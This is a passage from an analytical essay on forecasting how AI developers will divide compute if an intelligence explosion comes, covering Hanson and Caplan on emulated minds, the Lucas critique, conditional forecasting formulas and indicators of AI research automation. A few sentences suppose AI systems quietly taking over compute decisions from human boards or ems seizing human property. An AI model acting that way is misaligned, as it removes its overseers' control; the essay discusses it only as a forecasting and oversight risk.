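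In an exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), some participants compared humans trying to understand superhuman minds to insects trying to understand humans. Hal Finney replied that insects do rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. They predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them without understanding the rest. Hanson made the related point that a forecast can be more accurate than a guess without safely ruling anything out.

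This is enough to answer the strong claim, but it doesn't justify very detailed forecasts. A cockroach can tell that large animals are dangerous, but it can't predict next year's pest-control budget. Forecasting how one company will divide its compute is more like predicting that budget.

### A society of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tried to show by example how much ordinary social science could predict. An em is an emulation of a particular person's brain, and its owner can copy it and run it at different speeds. Hanson assumes cheap ems, strong competition and light regulation, then applies standard theories from economics and other fields to work out how such a society would live.

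Hanson's argument about wages is an example. If an em worker earns more than it costs to run another copy, somebody can profit by making one. The new copies compete for the same jobs, so pay falls until it is close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of that cost. The argument depends only on owners wanting profit and being able to make more copies, not on a theory of how the workers think. He accepts that strong global coordination to limit copying could prevent this.

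Compute would be scarcer in this world than almost anything else. Hanson thinks the em economy might double every month or so, and workers would still spend most of their income on hardware, energy and cooling. They would crowd into a few very dense cities, because fast minds lose time when signals travel far. A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would have to be within about 15 kilometres of another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Cities could divide up space and utilities by holding auctions in which people bid for combinations of resources. So scarcity would continue in Hanson's scenario, but auctions could replace the meetings in which people now argue over scarce resources.

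The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2016, thought Hanson's reasoning fails even if ems are possible. He mainly objected that the results depend on whose brains get copied. Owners would have good reason to copy humble workaholics who never complain, and a society of such people would be very different from one with normal human habits. There is no standard theory of who would be copied, so Caplan argued in an Econlib follow-up that year that standard theories are "not enough to even get started". He thought at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners chose the most robot-like people.

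Caplan's objection is stronger against predictions that depend more on the personality of the minds involved. It is strong against the book's predictions about marriage, religion and friendship, but much weaker against its prediction about wages, because owners would keep copying workers, even docile ones, until an extra one stopped being profitable.

Caplan also rejects Hanson's prediction that the economy would double every month. Hanson based it partly on 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days, which suggests that a factory might copy itself in weeks. Caplan replies that zoning rules, shortages of natural resources or a single task that ems did badly could each slow the whole economy. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate.

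Caplan also questions Hanson's hope that ordinary humans would live comfortably on their investments because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Thousands of years could pass for ems during one human year, he points out. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance would be about 40% per human year. That implies roughly 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the chance would be about 18%. Either figure would alarm anyone relying on property rights to last a decade. Caplan doubts that docile ems would rebel, but his arithmetic applies to any institution that has to survive many rounds of decisions by much faster minds.

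*The Age of Em* is also an easier test than today's AI would be, because ems have human mental habits. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, because language models already do substantial parts of AI research and nobody has emulated a human brain. His book shows that we can use economics to draw some conclusions about a society of very fast, easily copied workers, but it shows less about minds with unfamiliar goals.

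### When a measured relationship stops holding

Economists have a general warning, the Lucas critique, about forecasting past this kind of change. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

The usual example is inflation. Data from the 1960s seemed to show that a country could have less unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. But once workers and companies expected the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and it no longer reduced unemployment. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when people expected fairly stable prices.

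The same problem affects a forecast that a frontier developer will use between half and three-quarters of its compute for R&D in 2030. The published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 to 2026 fall roughly in that range. But the range reflects what managers thought an extra chip was worth in research and what it could earn serving customers, so it need not hold if those values change.

Suppose a developer splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, and each doubling of compute for either use adds the same value. If superhuman AI researchers then triple the value of each doubling of research compute, while the value of serving customers stays the same, the best share for research rises to 75%. If they make each doubling 50 times as valuable, it rises to 98%. These figures are only illustrative, and research's share could fall instead if better models made customers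 willing to pay far more. In either case, the range of past splits would be a poor guide to the new one.

Lucas proposed basing forecasts on what people want and what technology allows, because a change of policy is less likely to alter those. Here, a forecaster would predict that the developer will move chips to their most valuable use, then estimate how valuable each use will be. This is close to Hanson's method and has the same weakness. If AI systems allocated the chips, the forecaster would also need to know what those systems wanted.

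Relationships can also break before the event. A developer that expected superhuman AI researchers next year might stop selling spare compute now, and a supplier might refuse to fix its prices for a decade. Cloud providers are now asking for longer contracts, which suggests that they worry more about chips sitting idle than about missing out on a sharp rise in the chips' value.

### Two readings of economic history

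Disagreement about whether AI will break old relationships often depends on which history people trust. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra describes two "outside views", which are forecasts based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the present one.

People who expect slow change point to the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in that time without a visible jump in growth. On this view, new technologies keep growth at 2%, and AI will probably be the next to do so.

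People who expect fast change point to how economic growth has sped up over about 10,000 years. In 3000 BC, growth may have been about 0.1% a year, so an economy took roughly 700 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%. They explain the acceleration with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop weakened when families no longer had more children as they got richer, but AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves might restart it.

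Both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth, but they disagree about how much to trust estimates for ancient economies. The slow side says people have predicted a great acceleration with every new technology and have always been wrong. The fast side says critics keep naming bottlenecks that might prevent 1,000% annual growth without explaining why growth should stop at 2%, or even 10%. Cotra says she leans towards the fast side and may not be describing both sides fairly.

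The Lucas critique somewhat supports the fast side, because the 2% growth record comes from a period when nobody could manufacture workers. But the critique doesn't show how fast the economy would grow, and the ancient figures are too rough to settle that. Hanson used the long-run pattern to help justify his monthly doubling, and Caplan thought that was the weakest part of the argument.

Neither history offers much direct evidence about institutions. During the period of steady 2% growth, the United States created antitrust law, the Federal Reserve and export controls on computer chips. Even if AI doesn't raise growth, companies and governments could change how they divide compute.

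### Forecasts that may not fit together

Cotra also describes a panel she joined at DealBook, a business conference in New York. The moderator asked ten panellists whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. About seven said yes. He later asked whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years, and eight said yes. If both counts are right, at least five people said yes to both questions.

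Both answers could be true if, for example, companies adopt AI slowly, laws reserve some jobs for people, or customers prefer a human nurse or teacher. But AI that can do everything humans can do could also do most of the new jobs, so anyone who gives both answers needs to explain who would hire people. When Cotra asked, some panellists instead questioned what AGI meant or said it more or less existed already. They had probably been forecasting a much milder technology than the moderator had described. This is her recollection of a show of hands, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is.

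A forecast about compute can go wrong in the same way. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers by 2030 and quarterly budget meetings in 2031 should be able to say why the meetings would continue. The law might still make directors responsible for large spending decisions. If the only reason is that companies hold the meetings now, the forecaster has probably added the researchers to the forecast without considering what else they would change.

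Some people who write about AI and animal welfare think this mistake is widespread. They say campaigners often assume that advanced AI will solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals, while farm lobbies and food regulators keep blocking its sale. They argue that general AI would replace human labour and judgement everywhere, including in lobbying, campaigning and government. In their view, the only plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that the world becomes so strange that today's politics no longer matters.

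Their warning is useful, but they consider too few futures by considering only two. AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it was good at politics, and even then most organisations could take years to adopt it. During that time, familiar regulators would coexist with very unfamiliar technology. The argument becomes stronger once AI can do nearly all work and people let it.

### What should survive

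Predictions about compute rest on different kinds of support, and some of it is much more likely to last through an intelligence explosion:

| What the prediction rests on | Example | Should it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Data centres will need power and cooling | Yes | Better technology can do more with each watt, but it can't change physics |
| Scarcity and incentives | Owners will move compute to the uses they value most | Mostly | It holds for many kinds of minds, but the owners' goals could change |
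| Named organisations | OpenAI will still be renting chips from Microsoft in 2032 | Only if change is slow or contracts hold | A merger, a government order or one failed company could end it |
| Human decision speed | Executives will set compute budgets every quarter | Only where people must still decide | Brains won't speed up, but companies may stop waiting for them |

The prediction about incentives is the most useful of the four because it is fairly robust and still informative about behaviour, though scarcity alone doesn't guarantee a dispute.

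A correct prediction about how fast humans will act can still be misleading. A board could keep meeting every month long after an AI system had taken over all the important choices, including how the compute was used.

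## How to forecast when the change may come before the question resolves

A forecaster who has to say something about compute in 2030 doesn't need to choose between the persistence view and the discontinuity view. The forecaster can make one forecast for a world with an intelligence explosion and another for a world without one, then average them, weighting each by how likely that world is:

P(Y) = p × P(Y | E) + (1 − p) × P(Y | not E)

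Y is the event being forecast. E is an intelligence explosion before the question resolves, meaning before the date when somebody checks the answer, and p is the probability of E. P(Y | E) is a conditional forecast, the probability of Y if E happens.

Both sides can accept the formula, because it follows from the rules of probability, but they disagree about the numbers that go into it. On the persistence view, P(Y | E) and P(Y | not E) are close together for most questions about compute allocation, so p makes little difference to the forecast. On the discontinuity view, the two are far apart, or nobody can estimate P(Y | E).

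### A question about safety compute

Suppose the question is whether a particular developer will publish, by a set date, a figure showing that more than 10% of its compute goes to safety. Without an explosion this looks unlikely. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, and even OpenAI's 20% pledge in 2023 didn't lead to a published figure for what its safety team received, so the forecaster might say 10%. An explosion could push the answer either way. Alarmed officials might demand the figure, or the company might become more secretive as its research became more valuable. If the forecaster settles on 40% in that case, and thinks an explosion before the date is 30% likely, the answer is:

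0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

These inputs are only illustrative. With the same conditional forecasts, a p of 10% would give 13%, and a p of 50% would give 25%.

If the forecaster has no idea what would happen after an explosion, P(Y | E) could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(Y) lies between 0.07 and 0.37. The width of that range is 0.30, which is p. The width is p for any question, because the unknown part of the formula is p multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Even if Vinge's "opaque wall" hid everything after an explosion, the forecaster could still estimate the part of P(Y) that comes from the case where no explosion happens.

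Forecasters also rarely know nothing about P(Y | E). Scarcity and incentives should mostly survive an explosion, so a forecaster can usually rule out some values. Narrowing P(Y | E) to between 20% and 60% would narrow the answer to between 13% and 25%.

A good value for p is harder to find. Tadepalli's 49% can't be used because it is a share of simulations with no date attached. The forecaster also has to define an explosion, which Chan and colleagues call "tricky" and leave for future work. One option is to define it by software efficiency, which by their figures doubles about every 4.5 months, or grows about sixfold in a year and 256-fold in three. E could then mean a 256-fold gain within twelve months. A looser definition would raise p, but it would probably also bring P(Y | E) closer to the ordinary forecast, since a milder explosion would change less.

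### How the risk grows with time

The longer a question stays open, the more likely an explosion is to happen first. If the chance of an explosion is 10% in each year, given that none has happened yet, the chance of five years without one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so p is 41%. The table below keeps P(Y | not E) at 10% and treats P(Y | E) as completely unknown.

| Time until the question resolves | p | Possible range for P(Y) |
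|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 9–19% |
| 2 years | 19% | 8–27% |
| 5 years | 41% | 6–47% |
| 10 years | 65% | 3–69% |

A forecaster who ignored the explosion and answered 10% would be off by at most nine percentage points on the one-year question, but by as much as 37 on the five-year question. Ordinary methods, such as looking at recent budgets and signed contracts, therefore work fairly well for questions about next year. The more distant the question, the less it helps to refine the forecast for a world without an explosion. Correcting P(Y | not E) by five points changes the one-year answer by 4.5 points and the five-year answer by only three. For distant questions, the time would be better spent estimating p and what would follow an explosion.

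The yearly chance is unlikely to be constant, though. It should be low while people still lead most AI research, and rise as AI takes over that work. If it started at 2% and doubled every year, p would be 2% after one year, 6% after two and 51% after five. Someone who believed this would treat next year as almost normal, but would think the change more likely to come within five years than someone who used a constant 10%.

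The explosion's timing within the period also matters. One that began a week before the deadline would hardly affect whether a company had published a figure. If an explosion needs about a year to change the answer, the forecaster should count only explosions that begin at least a year before the deadline. For the five-year question with a constant 10% chance each year, this lowers p from 41% to 34%.

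People can plan around a range as wide as 6–47%, even though it is not much use as a single forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Large language models drafted most of that report for the research organisation RAND, and people directed, revised and fact-checked it. Its advice suits questions with a high p, where a regulator could prepare one plan for a world with an explosion and another for a world without one. The probability would still affect how much to spend on each plan.

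### Milestones instead of dates

Some questions become easier to forecast when they are tied to an event instead of a date. A forecaster can ask whether a company will still hold quarterly budget meetings a year after AI starts to lead half of its research, instead of whether it will hold them in 2030. The answer then depends on how companies respond to automation, not on when it arrives.

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research move around a lot. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens during 2027. In late 2025 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he then moved his median date for a related milestone, an "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028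 in three months. Anyone who had used his dates to forecast 2029 would have had to redo the forecast, but a forecast for the year after the Automated Coder arrives could have stayed the same.

The Automated Coder also shows how hard it is to choose a good milestone. It is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess when the milestone had been reached. Anthropic's measure of how much research Claude leads is easier to use because the company publishes a number, though Anthropic does the rating itself.

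Intermediate milestones let people test a forecast before its main date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction should have been more precise and included intermediate predictions for the period before 2027. People could then have checked whether events were on course, instead of waiting until 2027 to learn only whether the prediction came true.

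Even with milestones, some decisions still depend on dates. A regulator writing a five-year budget has to know how likely the milestone is within five years. But forecasting the milestone's timing separately from its consequences lets people disagree about the timing while agreeing about the consequences, and update one forecast without changing the other.

### Conditional questions

The mixture formula already uses two conditional forecasts, and it helps to ask for them separately. Two people who both say 19% may agree about everything. But one may expect an explosion that changes little while the other thinks an explosion is unlikely but would change a great deal, in which case they would disagree about what to prepare for.

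Forecasters can also condition on something people control. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't learn from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. It would be more useful to ask how likely the developer is to publish its safety share if the law requires regular reports on compute, and how likely if it doesn't. The difference between the answers wouldn't be due only to the law, because companies in a country that passed such a law would probably already be under pressure to publish.

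AI Futures Project says its current forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, so that assumption has already failed at times. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow progress a lot, the group's dates apply only to the other 70%.

Scoring is a bigger problem, because if p is 30% and well calibrated, the explosion doesn't happen 70% of the time. In those cases, nobody finds out whether the forecast for a world with an explosion was any good. Forecasters therefore get regular feedback about the ordinary world but almost none about the explosion, which they understand least.

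### Choosing indicators in advance

While a question is open, evidence will arrive about whether an explosion is under way. People who have already committed to a view can explain away almost any of it, so it helps to agree beforehand what would count. Chan and colleagues' list of what governments might require companies to report is a good starting point. They sort the information by its purpose:

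- To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back research. They would also need better estimates of r, which require data on how companies divide research spending among people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers.
- To notice that one has started, they would track the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of progress, for example in algorithmic efficiency.
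- To understand the risks to oversight, they would need to know how companies decide to use AI more widely in their own research, where it takes part in high-stakes decisions, who oversees it, and what incidents have occurred.

This list fits the mixture formula well. Information about likelihood helps set p, and signs that an explosion has started would push p towards 1. Information about oversight helps estimate P(Y | E), because it shows whether people would still be making the decisions the question is about.

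An earlier paper that shares some of the same authors goes into more detail. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics and discuss how practical each one is. Three are especially relevant to compute:

| Indicator | How to measure it | What a rise might mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result | Software is improving faster | Companies may have to run extra tests or train extra models |
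| Share of research automated | Surveys, time tracking, or ratings of who leads each task | AI is replacing human work | The staff or companies concerned often do the reporting |
| Division of compute | Share used to run AI inside the company | AI researchers are doing more of the work | Companies must first sort their workloads into categories |

The paper also suggests tracking how much of the research budget is spent on compute instead of staff. It describes this number and the division of compute as relatively easy for a company to collect. Companies could report commercially sensitive numbers in confidence to a government, which might publish only industry totals.

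No single indicator is enough. The share of research that AI does could rise a lot without any acceleration if, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, developers need more automation to keep up the current pace. A rising share together with faster algorithmic progress would be much stronger evidence. The pace of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure when estimating the likelihood of an explosion, because it accounts for more of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model than all other inputs combined.

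Companies have started to publish some of these numbers, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions both when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research and when it can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. By Anthropic's count, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, so planners have good reason to decide now what to do at 50%.

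Agreeing on a threshold also lets forecasters decide in advance how far to change their minds. Suppose an indicator would cross its threshold in 80% of worlds where an explosion was coming and in 20% of worlds where it wasn't. Starting from p = 30%, a crossing would raise p to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If the indicator stayed below the threshold, p would fall to about 10%. The forecast for the safety compute question would move from 19% to 29% with a crossing, or to 13% without one. This assumes that the indicator is relevant to that question only as evidence of whether an explosion is coming. The percentages are invented, but writing down numbers like these in advance makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence later.

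One person has already done something similar for *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Once people act on an indicator, it may become less reliable. If a company faced limits once AI did half its research, it would have a reason to describe more of the work as human-led. Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a target for the chip industry, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely believed forecast of an intelligence explosion might attract more investment and bring the explosion closer, or frighten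 governments into preventing it.

### Questions that stop making sense

The mixture formula assumes that Y will be either true or false on the day the question resolves, but some questions will have no clear answer by then. The developer in the safety question might have merged with a rival, or the government might have taken over its data centres. It could also be hard to separate safety research from other research if the same AI researchers did both and switched every few minutes.

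A forecasting question can become impossible to score even without an intelligence explosion. A survey at the end of 2024 asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the organisers couldn't score the question.

Definitions can cause trouble too. If OpenAI's new safety monitoring added 20% to the company's total compute use, it would make up about 17% of the new total, enough to pass the 10% mark without any extra safety research. The question therefore needs a rule on whether monitoring counts. One advantage is that the question depends on what OpenAI publishes, so it resolves as no if OpenAI publishes no figure, and nobody has to discover a secret one.

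Organisers usually cancel a question that no longer makes sense, but this distorts the forecast if most cancellations happen after an explosion. If they cancelled the safety question whenever E occurred, forecasters would be scored only in the world without an explosion, and their best answer would be 10% instead of 19%. A policymaker who read that 10% as the chance of the company publishing the figure would be misled. Over many questions, forecasters who never thought about an explosion would also look as skilled as those who did, because nobody would score them in the cases where it mattered.

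Question writers can reduce the problem by naming a successor in advance, for example "the company or any body that takes over most of its compute". They can ask about something that should keep its meaning, such as whether any public document gives the share. They can also add "the question no longer applies" as a third answer and have forecasters estimate how likely it is. These changes don't help with motivation. Forecasters may put less thought into the case where an intelligence explosion has just happened, because they may not care much about winning points or a small prize in that world.

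### How forecasts have done so far

The survey that included the persuasion question is one of the best tests of year-ahead AI forecasts. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

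| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
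| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but did worse on real-world outcomes. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to high, and it did. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which experienced forecasters and biology experts also badly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological threats. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting compute budgets, because a budget is more like revenue than like a test score.

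People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on year-ahead questions as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of ordinary progress gave little indication of which group was right about the longer term, so a good record on year-ahead questions is weak evidence that a forecaster has the right probability for the change coming before a question resolves.

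The State of AI Report, an annual review, has kept a longer record. It graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction was, since bold predictions often fail. But it shows that even people who follow AI closely get many one-year predictions wrong.

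There is much less evidence on long-range forecasts, because few have resolved. Sarma and colleagues note that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. AI researchers' survey answers have also shifted a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier but was still 2116. Much of the 69-year gap between the two medians must come from how the surveys worded the questions, since machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job.

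Forecasts can also be expected to get less accurate with time because errors compound. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. If forecasters underestimated growth by the same factor every year, their forecast would be too low by a factor of about 25 after five years. This can happen even if nothing breaks the trend, and an intelligence explosion would add to the error.

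*AI 2027* is unusual in saying where its own forecasts become less reliable. It considers those up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmarks. From 2027, AI is speeding up AI research in the scenario, and the paper says events could move up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but it judged the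 real lead among the top US companies to be two months at most.

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about compute, so they averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. One prediction about the length of coding tasks was either about right or roughly 50% too fast, depending on whether the grader used the group's model or a graph of it that contained an error. They also graded their own predictions, though they published each one and its result in a spreadsheet.

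At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. AI Futures Project also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A later update in 2026 raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. At 80%, without the allowance for slower growth, the jump would run from mid-2027 to autumn 2028. An error in pace matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. At 65%, events fall about three months behind the scenario in its first nine months, and about a year behind by the end of its third year.

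These gradings all cover the period in which the writers expected ordinary trends to hold. They don't yet test what *AI 2027* predicts for the period after AI starts to speed up its own development, including who would control the compute.
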